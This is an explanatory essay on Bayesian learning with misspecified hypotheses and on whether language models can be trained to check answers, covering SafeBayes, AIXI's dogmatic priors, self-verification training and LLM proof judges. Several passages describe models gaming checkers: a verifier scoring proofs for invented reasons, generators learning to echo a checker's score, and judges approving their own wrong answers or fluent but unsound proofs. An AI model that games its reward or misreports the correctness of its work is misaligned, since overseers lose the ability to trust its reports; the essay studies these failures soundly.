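A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning agents, explains that for Bayes' rule to lead to the truth, the learner has to give a positive probability to anything that might actually happen. It does so if the true process is among its hypotheses and has a positive prior, a condition called realizability. Its forecasts then gradually come to match those of someone who knows the true process.

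Even a tiny prior on the true hypothesis can be enough. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner considers three hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 40%, 50% or 70%. It gives the 50% hypothesis a prior of one in a million and divides the rest equally between the other two. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the learner is more than 99.9% sure that the coin is fair. If the prior for the 50% hypothesis had been zero, its probability would have stayed at zero however many times the coin was tossed.

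Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction considers the same programs as AIXI, with the same weights, and is meant to leave out as little as possible. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites his theorem that the length of the shortest program describing the true process limits the total squared gap between the method's forecasts and forecasts made with knowledge of that process. So if a short program produces the data, the method learns quickly. But no computer can run it, and every real learner has to leave out some hypotheses.

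### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose the learner considers only 40% and 70%, with equal priors, and the coin is still fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 40% hypothesis by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds favor 40% by (8/7)^50, or about 794 to 1.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Learner's odds |
|---|---|
| 45 | about 417,000 to 1 for the 40% hypothesis |
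| 50 | about 794 to 1 for the 40% hypothesis |
| 55 | about 1.5 to 1 for the 40% hypothesis |
| 60 | about 348 to 1 for the 70% hypothesis |

In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives between 45 and 55 heads about 73% of the time, so luck greatly affects the learner's confidence. About one time in seven, the results favour the 70% hypothesis. More data make the learner more confident without making it right. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10^29 to 1 in favour of the 40% hypothesis, even though the coin is fair.

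This learner is coherent, so nobody can sell it a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. But it will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on tails and is worth only 50 cents. At that price, it loses an average of 10 cents per bet, and none of its hypotheses would explain why.

The learner prefers the 40% hypothesis because it is less inaccurate. Statisticians measure this inaccuracy by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the logarithm of an outcome's true probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is about 0.020 per toss for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis. The difference of 0.067 adds up to about 6.7 over 100 tosses, which corresponds to a factor of *e*^6.7, or roughly 800, in favor of the 40% hypothesis.

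*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false ends up near the ones that diverge least from the truth. Those hypotheses may be good enough. QuantEcon's economics lesson *Incorrect Models* works through a case in which a learner with two false hypotheses eventually learns something useful, though false.

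A Bayesian learner also keeps one guarantee when all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a forecaster loses one point if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two points if it gave 1/4, and another point for each further halving. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian learner's total loss can exceed that of any of its hypotheses only by a limited amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior probability. For a prior of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 points, no matter how many forecasts the learner makes.

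That limit does not help much if all the hypotheses forecast badly. Suppose a stranger offers a bet on every toss of a coin. The learner picks a side, wins $2 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. If all its hypotheses say that the coin has a fixed bias, it expects to gain at least 50 cents per toss. But the stranger secretly controls how the coin lands, so the learner loses $1 every time. It keeps revising its estimate of the bias because none of its hypotheses allows for the stranger's control. A tax firm could make the same mistake if it estimated a fixed rate of fraud while the fraudsters were studying its checks.

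### Intervals and updates under a wrong model

Misspecification can also distort a learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose the firm takes 1,000 returns from 100 preparers, ten from each, and each preparer gets all ten right or all ten wrong. A learner that treats the returns as independent counts 1,000 pieces of evidence when there are only 100. Its 95% interval for the error rate is too narrow by a factor of about 3.2 and contains the true rate only about 46% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that this kind of gap between stated and actual coverage can be arbitrarily large.

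Knowing that a system updates by Bayes' rule is therefore not very informative. Under the martingale condition, a learner's average belief after an update equals its prior. The working paper *Misspecified Bayesianism* shows that this condition becomes much weaker if the learner's model of the evidence may be wrong. The prior then only has to be a mixture of the average later belief and some other distribution.

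Suppose the firm's model always starts with a 50% chance that a return is right and ends, on average, at 90%. Bayes' rule forbids this predictable change if the model's assumptions about the evidence are correct, but allows it if they are wrong. For example, the model could wrongly assign probability 5/9 to ending at 90% and 4/9 to ending at 0%, which average to the 50% it started with. The paper concludes that when there are finitely many possibilities and the prior excludes none of them, Bayes' rule puts essentially no restrictions on what the learner believes afterwards.

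Bayesians often defend their theory by pointing out that learners who share more and more evidence will almost certainly converge on the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2020) examines ways this can fail. In the worst case, the learner becomes certain of a false hypothesis.

### When the best hypothesis loses

The coin learner at least prefers the better of its two hypotheses in the long run. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data on which a Bayesian learner did worse than that. On half of the draws, they chose *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to random noise around zero. On the other half, they set both to zero. The best prediction of *y* is therefore always zero.

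The learner's hypotheses included the flat line that makes this prediction, as well as curves with up to 50 terms. But every hypothesis wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. After 100 data points, the learner preferred complicated curves that fitted the noise. In a related experiment with many input variables, its squared error was about three times that of the best available hypothesis until it had seen about 100 points.

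The points that lay exactly on the right line caused the failure. By mixing many curves, the learner gave those points a much higher probability than the best single hypothesis, the flat line, did. As a result, it assigned better probabilities to the data than the flat line did but predicted *y* poorly, so someone who tested only the probabilities would have missed the problem.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, makes the learner respond less strongly to evidence. It takes the probability of the data under each hypothesis, raises it to a power called the learning rate, and multiplies the result by the prior. With a rate of 1 this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and with a rate of 0 the evidence has no effect. SafeBayes chooses the rate based on how well the learner would have predicted each new data point. In the experiment with curves, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well.

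At a learning rate of 0.4, the coin learner's odds after 50 heads and 50 tails would be 14 to 1, down from 794 to 1. That confidence is more reasonable, but the learner would still favour a false hypothesis because lowering the learning rate does not add the missing hypothesis.

These results come from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say researchers still need to find out how often the problem occurs in real data. The experiments show that a formal framework can fail on a simple problem even when its hypotheses include a good answer. They don't show that it is worse than the alternatives, because several standard methods that do not use Bayes' rule also did badly on the same data.

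### An ideal agent with a bad prior

Realizability is also not enough for an agent that has to choose actions. AIXI gives a positive prior to every computable environment, so realizability holds whenever its environment is computable. But AIXI learns only from the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a badly chosen prior can keep it from ever trying the right actions.

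A "dogmatic prior" can be built for any policy that a program can carry out, such as approving every tax return. It gives a high weight to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it does anything else. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this environment.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the punishing environment starts with about 99% of the weight. If the agent deviates from the policy, its expected reward is at most about 0.01, even if every other environment gives it the full reward of 1. So it approves every return as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. The agent is useless as a checker even though its beliefs are coherent, it updates by Bayes' rule, and it maximises expected value.

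Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", which makes every policy equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with a random sequence, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. They acknowledge this prior is unnatural, because the shortest program it allows is longer than the agent's life.

The weights in Solomonoff's prediction method depend on the programming language used to write the programs, but changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such result holds for AIXI. They also show that every policy meets the standard by which AIXI was earlier claimed to be optimal, which is that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one.

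An agent can protect itself from a bad prior by exploring. In Thompson sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a way to alleviate AIXI's failures. According to Demski and Garrabrant, Thompson sampling makes the agent behave optimally in the long run in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce. But exploration can do harm, as it would if a tax firm's checker approved faulty returns in order to learn from the results.

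Exploration can also give the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job who occasionally steals at random to learn the consequences. An interviewer who can read the applicant's intentions may be unable to foresee a random theft, so the applicant benefits from it. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a settled habit of stealing.

### The cost of the calculation

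Even with good hypotheses and a good prior, the calculation may take too long. Suppose the firm wants to find the most probable combination of right and wrong lines in a tax return, where a mistake in one line makes mistakes in others more likely. A return with 20 lines has about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but a set of accounts with 300 lines has about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check this way.

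Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, explain that this problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Approximation does not help in general, because it is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed level such as 10%.

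These results, like the theorems about computable models, concern the hardest cases. If each line depended only on the line before it, a program could work through the 300 lines in order and keep only the best combination for each state of the current line. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for such restrictions. A firm can therefore get exact Bayesian answers for a narrow task with a simple structure. The essay's author hopes for assurances about much more general systems. A Bayesian system that general would have to approximate and would make errors, as a language model does.

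### Three attempts to repair the theory

Standard Bayesian theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so a Bayesian must already know the trillionth digit of π. A real reasoner would give each possible digit a 10% chance until somebody calculated it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow search for proofs is still running, and treats those probabilities as market prices. It guarantees that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The probabilities also become coherent in the long run. A computer can run the method in principle, but it is far too slow to be useful, and the guarantee includes no practical limit on how long good answers take.

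Reflective oracles deal with agents that have to predict each other. An agent cannot usually include another agent of its own size among its hypotheses, especially if the other agent is also predicting it. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. If a program asks whether it is more likely than not to print 1 and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, the oracle answers "yes" half the time. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 50%, so neither answer is false. With such an oracle, Bayesian agents can satisfy realizability even when their world contains other agents like them, but no ordinary program can compute all the oracle's answers.

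Infra-Bayesianism addresses misspecification most directly. Each hypothesis is a set of possible processes, and the agent judges an action by how well it would do under the worst process in the set. One hypothesis could be that the stranger's coin may land either way on any toss, for any reason. An agent with this hypothesis would refuse the stranger's bets, since the worst case is losing every time. The true process only has to be in one of the sets, which is a much easier condition to meet than exact realizability. But the agent's caution would also make it refuse the same bets on an honest coin until it had a reason to rule out the worst case. Researchers can work out the right choices in simple environments, but the general theory has no practical algorithm for problems as broad as those people give to language models.

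SafeBayes is much more modest than any of these, and it runs on an ordinary computer. It does not solve the problem of self-reference or of a missing hypothesis.

### Training a network towards Bayesian answers

A model that only imitates good reasoning might stop when the context changes. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post, argues that language models' rationality is brittle for this reason. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing human text, which contains anger and bad arguments as well as careful reasoning. The advantage of an explicit update rule is that it applies the same way every time. However, the post barely discusses training that scores a model on whether its answers are true. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does that, at least for mathematics and programming.

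The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" combines the two approaches by training a neural network to approximate the answers a Bayesian would give. Most of the computation happens during training, so the trained network can quickly estimate the result of a long calculation without going through 2^300 combinations each time.

Qiu and co-authors successfully taught language models Bayes' rule, which suggests that such training can work on a small scale. But the hardness results still apply, so a network that answers quickly will probably be inaccurate on some questions, and its developers need a way to find out which. Training also doesn't remove misspecification. If a network learned to copy the coin learner perfectly, it would be just as sure of the 40% hypothesis. To do better, it would need a wider range of hypotheses, but once that range became too large for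 an exact calculation, nobody could use one to check the network's answers.

### The debate over strong Bayesianism

Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian theory defines an ideal of rationality and that people should understand less capable reasoners in terms of it. Such an ideal might show developers what to aim for even if nobody can reach it, but Richard Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that it is too different from real thinking to do so. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

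Ngo compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. If the table contained the best action for every possible situation over the next million years, the machine would act perfectly, but it would not reason, and studying it would teach us little about systems that do. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar, because it simulates every logically possible universe.

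Ngo also points out that people who try to imitate the ideal must ignore much of it. An ideal Bayesian never reconsiders old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion from it. It gives weight to every far-fetched hypothesis, and it gains nothing from making a prediction in advance. A person who copied these habits would reason badly. He thinks people use their own judgement to decide which parts of the theory to follow, and then give the theory the credit.

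The usual reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, who claims that an approximation works only to the extent that it matches the ideal Bayesian calculation. Ngo admitted in the discussion below his essay that he had not properly rebutted this. Another commenter compared the ideal to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine with the highest possible efficiency. Writing its equations on a car won't make the car more efficient, but a good engine designer should know them.

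Ngo replied that the reason to trust an idealisation is that it works in practice, and that large neural networks had succeeded with very little theory behind them. A defender of Bayesian methods answered that these networks needed enormous amounts of data and would fail at a small company with a few thousand examples. That answer is now partly outdated, because developers can adapt a pretrained language model with a few thousand examples, although pretraining still takes enormous amounts of data.

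SafeBayes is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the standard learner followed Bayes' rule exactly and predicted badly, while SafeBayes deliberately departed from the rule and did well. Yudkowsky could reply that the standard learner had already departed from the ideal by leaving out the true hypothesis, and that SafeBayes partly made up for this. That is reasonable, but it means bringing one part of a system closer to the ideal can make the whole system worse. A developer who can't include every hypothesis needs experiments to find out whether stricter use of Bayes' rule will help.

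The best case for the ideal in that discussion is an anecdote about a company's spelling and grammar checker. Years of small changes had obscured the checker's code, but a programmer noticed that it was multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence, with different exponents on the two terms where they should have been equal. The programmer then found that the company had partly tested the checker on data used to train it, which made the unequal exponents look good. Fixing the test and the exponents improved the checker. Knowing the theory helped the programmer find a fault that ordinary testing had hidden, which supports the missing-framework view's claim that explicit rules make errors easier to trace.

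The repaired checker still didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, because the programmer left the two exponents equal to each other but different from 1. A shared exponent like this has the same form as the learning rate in SafeBayes.

### Whether human experts are a fair comparison

People check complicated work without doing Bayesian calculations. One of Ngo's commenters, who had been a data journalist for a decade, wrote that data journalists very rarely used such calculations to establish the truth, and that forecasting and policy evaluation didn't mainly rely on them either. This is one person's impression, but it matches the experience of accountants, editors and doctors.

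A Bayesian could reply that the brain does the calculations unconsciously. Kwisthout and colleagues note that Bayesian models describe and predict many aspects of human vision, movement and language learning. But the hardness results apply to the brain too, so if it approximates Bayes' rule, it must do so on restricted kinds of problem. Ngo accepts that parts of the brain may work this way but doubts that human intelligence as a whole does, given the many known biases in how people update their beliefs.

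If the Bayesian is right, evolution and training have built an approximate framework into people's brains, and training might also build one into a language model. If the Bayesian is wrong, people check things reliably without such a framework, so a reliable checker doesn't need one.

The comparison does not show that language models are as reliable as experts. An accountant who finds an odd expense can call the client, ask for the receipt and think of an explanation she had not considered, such as a second business the client forgot to mention. Adding a hypothesis matters because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses a learner already has. A language model can also suggest new explanations and, with the right tools, request documents, but a firm would have to test how well it does both.

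Scale makes it less fair to compare a model with an accountant. If an accountant misunderstands a tax rule, her own clients suffer, and a colleague who learned the rule elsewhere may notice. If 10,000 firms use the same model, it can make the same mistake for all of them, and a second copy will probably approve it. A firm may therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence about a model than about an accountant with the same error rate.

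## Whether a language model can be trained to check answers

A firm that wants stronger evidence about a model can measure how well it checks answers and try to train it to check better. Training might work because checking an answer often takes less effort than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes many attempts to solve but is easy to check once finished. A team of engineers may need years to write a website like Instagram, but a user can quickly tell whether it works. If most tasks were like this, a model could recognise right answers that it could not reliably produce.

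### Is checking easier than answering?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than answering because of a biased choice of examples. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard to solve. Wentworth says this shows only that checking is easier than answering when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that stops, which is easy to do, although no program can tell in every case whether a given program stops.

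One commenter gives the example of multiplying two 500-digit primes, which a computer can do almost instantly. Someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and that could take longer than a lifetime.

Other commenters reply that whoever asks for an answer can also ask for evidence. The person who made the number can provide its two factors, and someone who asked for a program that stops can reject any program that is too complicated to follow. A tax firm does the same when it asks for a receipt with every expense. But the checker then has to reject some right answers that come without enough evidence.

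Asking for evidence works less well against an adversary, who will look for faults that both the checker and the person relying on it will miss. Developers can create the same problem unintentionally when they train a model to win a checker's approval, because the training also rewards every faulty answer that the checker fails to catch.

Faults are easier to confirm than to find. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug is real if a language model points it out. An approval is harder to confirm. A checker can reject a tax return by finding one wrong line, which the accountant can then look at, but to approve the return it has to be right about every line, and it has no single line to show her. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta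 Compared To Christiano*, argues that a single property can make it unsafe to delegate safety work to an AI system, if that property is both essential and hard to check.

### The cost of approving wrong answers

The harm from false acceptances depends partly on how many of the answers being checked are wrong. Suppose a checker approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Answers that are right before checking | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Approved answers that are wrong |
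|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 57% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% | 65% |

The checker works well on easy questions, but on hard ones most of the answers it approves are wrong. To keep wrong answers at 12% of those it approves when only 10% of all answers are right, it would have to approve just 1.5% of the wrong ones.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a checker will approve a wrong answer. Suppose a system keeps producing answers to a hard question until the checker approves one, and every answer is wrong. If the checker has an independent 20% chance of approving each wrong answer, it will approve at least one of the first ten with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A checker that is accurate enough to check each tax return once may therefore be too lenient to select the best of many attempts or to supply the reward in training.

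### Early failures

The first experiments on self-checking gave discouraging results. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of self-correction by Huang and co-authors (2024) for the finding that language models without special training cannot reliably detect errors in their own reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on planning problems by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati for the view that models cannot check their own answers.

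Pan, Yan and colleagues found that models can be poor at checking their own answers without training. They had three small models answer questions, check their answers, and revise the ones they rejected. Across four tests, this changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 27.4% to 27.1%, that of Llama 3.2 3B from 22.8% to 22.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.7% to 28.5%. On AIME24, a set of hard contest problems, Qwen2.5-7B got about 5% of its answers right and correctly judged whether an answer was right only 12.9% of the time. If both figures cover the same answers, the model approved at least 86% of its wrong answers.

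Nobody had trained these models specifically to check their work, and the usual training for mathematics does not teach it. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *FABSVer* that models trained with verifiable rewards often judge their own wrong solutions to be right. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model is not penalized for approving a wrong one. They instead have the model give an answer and a verdict on it together, and they reward both. A right answer receives a reward of 1 with a right verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one. A wrong answer receives 0.25 with a right verdict and 0 with a wrong one.

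Rewarding the verdict itself is the main change since the early experiments, which therefore show little about what training can achieve.

### Training to answer and training to check

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They rewarded one copy of each model only for solving mathematics problems and another only for judging its own solutions. The second copy attempted each problem several times, a program checked the attempts against a reference answer, and the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for it to judge.

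They then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions, and how many problems they solved on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Verdicts right, before training | Verdicts right, trained to answer | Verdicts right, trained to check | Problems solved, trained to answer | Problems solved, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
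| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to check answers also makes it better at answering, but that getting better at answering does not improve its checking. The models trained to check solved about as many problems as those trained to answer, and used less text. The largest one used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to recognise when a solution was probably wrong, and so used less text on checks that changed nothing.

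The table only partly supports the first half of their conclusion. Training to answer had no effect on the smallest model's checking and worsened the middle model's, but it improved the largest model's verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as training to check did. *FABSVer* also reports that the gap between the rewards for checking and answering shrinks noticeably as models get larger, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found self-checking does not naturally improve with size. Experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters cannot show whether the gap persists in much larger ones.

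These results favour the engineering view, since changing the reward improved checking in the same kind of network. But the largest model's verdicts were still wrong three times in ten, and every reward in the experiment depended on a reference answer.

### How DeepSeek trained a checker for proofs

A mathematical proof is harder to grade than a number, because a program cannot simply compare it with a reference answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language:

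1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
2. They trained a checker, which they call a verifier, to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.
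3. This reward had a loophole, because the checker could give a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Experts therefore scored the checker's reports as well, and the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
4. They trained a generator to write proofs, using the checker's score as the reward. The generator also had to grade each of its own proofs.
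5. The improved generator wrote proofs with subtler mistakes, which became new training material for the checker.

The self-grading in step 4 was necessary because a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate checker easily found flaws. The new reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment scored higher if its grade was close to the checker's and if the meta-verifier found its reasons sound. The table shows the highest reward available in each case.

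| Checker's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 1 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the generator's best score for its own proof is the one the checker gives. The generator can increase its reward by fixing the faults first, since a proof that the checker scores at 1 can earn the full reward. But it learns to match the checker's score whether or not that score is right. If the checker misses a fault, the generator is fully rewarded both for writing the faulty proof and for scoring it highly.

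The meta-verifier improved the checker's reasons but not the accuracy of the checker's scores for proofs. The average score it gave the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

### The human labels and the results

Experts scored the first proofs, the checker's reports, and some of the new proofs that the generator wrote later. This last task took longer as the mistakes became subtler. In the final two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The checker examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier judged every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or set them aside for experts.

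The procedure relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. It fails when the checker misses a fault on every attempt, because the proof is then labelled correct and the next checker learns to approve it.

For hard contest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the result.

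| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, where the highest human score was 90. Each proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is strong evidence against the claim that a language model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. But 20 solved problems are too few to establish a very low rate of false acceptance. Even if they were a random sample and every approval was right, up to 14% of approvals in general could be wrong, at 95% confidence.

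### Learning from the majority

When no experts or reference answers are available, a model can try to label its own answers by majority vote. It answers a question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, but 20 of a model's 32 attempts give 12. Training then rewards 12, so the model gives it more often, and the next vote is even more one-sided. Pan, Yan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

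Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model's attempts for matching the majority answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time and did not improve during training. At first about 95% of the individual rewards were still correct, because when the majority answer is wrong, an attempt that gives a different wrong answer correctly earns nothing. As the attempts converged on the same wrong answers, the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%.

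CoVerRL adds self-checking to the vote. The model checks a sample of the solutions that reach the majority answer, and training uses the question only if most of these checks pass. To train the checker, the method treats the majority answer as right and the least common answer as wrong. Some of these labels are wrong, but the checker can still learn from them if most are right. As the checker improves, it removes more of the wrong labels. With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of right labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct.

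All three models learned to solve more problems than with voting alone, by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Revision also helped after this training, although it had made two of the models slightly worse beforehand. The table shows how often each model judged its own answers correctly. MATH500 and AIME24 test mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions, which the models did not see in this training.

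| Model | MATH500, before and after | AIME24, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8%, 81.2% | 11.7%, 48.9% | 38.7%, 57.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0%, 77.2% | 55.8%, 75.6% | 56.9%, 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0%, 86.5% | 12.9%, 58.8% | 35.7%, 58.4% |

Pan, Yan and colleagues say these checkers generalise well. The gains on MATH500 are large, but the scores on the other benchmarks are less impressive than they look. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.2% of the GPQA questions correctly on its first attempt, so a checker that rejected every answer would have been right 63.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the trained checker. On AIME24, rejecting everything would have been right 85.4% of the time. Such a checker would be useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure, but the comparison suggests that the trained model still approved many wrong answers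 to hard questions.

### Frontier models as judges of proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared language models with human experts on 1,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems. The experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or 7 as a pass. The models received a correct solution along with the proof they had to judge. Three cheap models judged all 1,000 proofs, and two expensive ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged a sample of 200. His figures imply the following rates:

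| Judge | Right proofs approved | Wrong proofs approved | Approved proofs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.0% | 17.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 18.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 18.2% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| The three cheap models, if all must approve | 77.7% | 6.8% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is close to the imaginary checker that approved 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Experts had failed about a third of the proofs that Claude approved, partly because only 29% of the proofs in its sample were right. Some of those failed proofs probably had only minor errors, since even a proof that an expert graded 5 counts as wrong.

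Requiring all three cheap models to approve a proof reduced the false acceptance rate to 6.8%, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the correct proofs. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for someone who can ask for another proof. If only 10% of the proofs were correct on a harder set of problems, about 44% of the approved proofs would still be wrong at the same rates.

More expensive models did not clearly give better verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.0016 per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 about $0.16, yet they agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions about equally often. Grayzel suggests that having the correct solution spared weaker judges much of the work, and he makes no claim about judging without a correct solution.

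Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, removed that help. They gave six models only a problem and a proof, and averaged the share of correct proofs each model approved with the share of incorrect proofs it rejected. A model that approved everything would score 50%. Qwen3.5-35B scored lowest, at 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 87.7%. On average, the smaller models approved incorrect proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

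Every model often made two kinds of mistake when judging proofs. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and accepted it. At other times it supplied an argument that the proof was missing, then approved the proof as though the argument had been there.

Naik and colleagues used this habit in a prompt that told the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any real repair. They used an AI coding agent to search for more prompts of this kind. With 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified all but 3 of 140 errors, although another model had labelled those errors and the researchers inspected only 15 of the labels. A single prompt from this set could lead the model to reject more than a third of the correct proofs, so they assembled a more balanced set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one test from 75.5%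 to 85.2%, so the model already had much of the ability it needed, and better instructions brought it out.

But this sensitivity to prompts can also make a model worse at checking. Instructing GPT-5.2 to grade strictly, step by step, reduced its score by 27.3 points, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. A firm that measures a checker's error rates with one prompt can't assume those rates hold for another.

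### Generous graders

Another weakness is that some models grade university-level proofs too generously. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models then graded the same work. Four of the seven gave noticeably higher scores than the experts did, inflating the average by up to 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.5), 0.20 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.30 (Qwen 2.5 Max) and 0.36 (Llama 4 Maverick).

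Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed, which would make it almost useless as a filter.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that models sometimes rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic, and they cite other studies in which judges favoured an authoritative style. This bias is a particular problem when checking language models, because their wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones. Gonzalez and colleagues also conclude that skill at solving problems does not guarantee reliable grading, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for small models.

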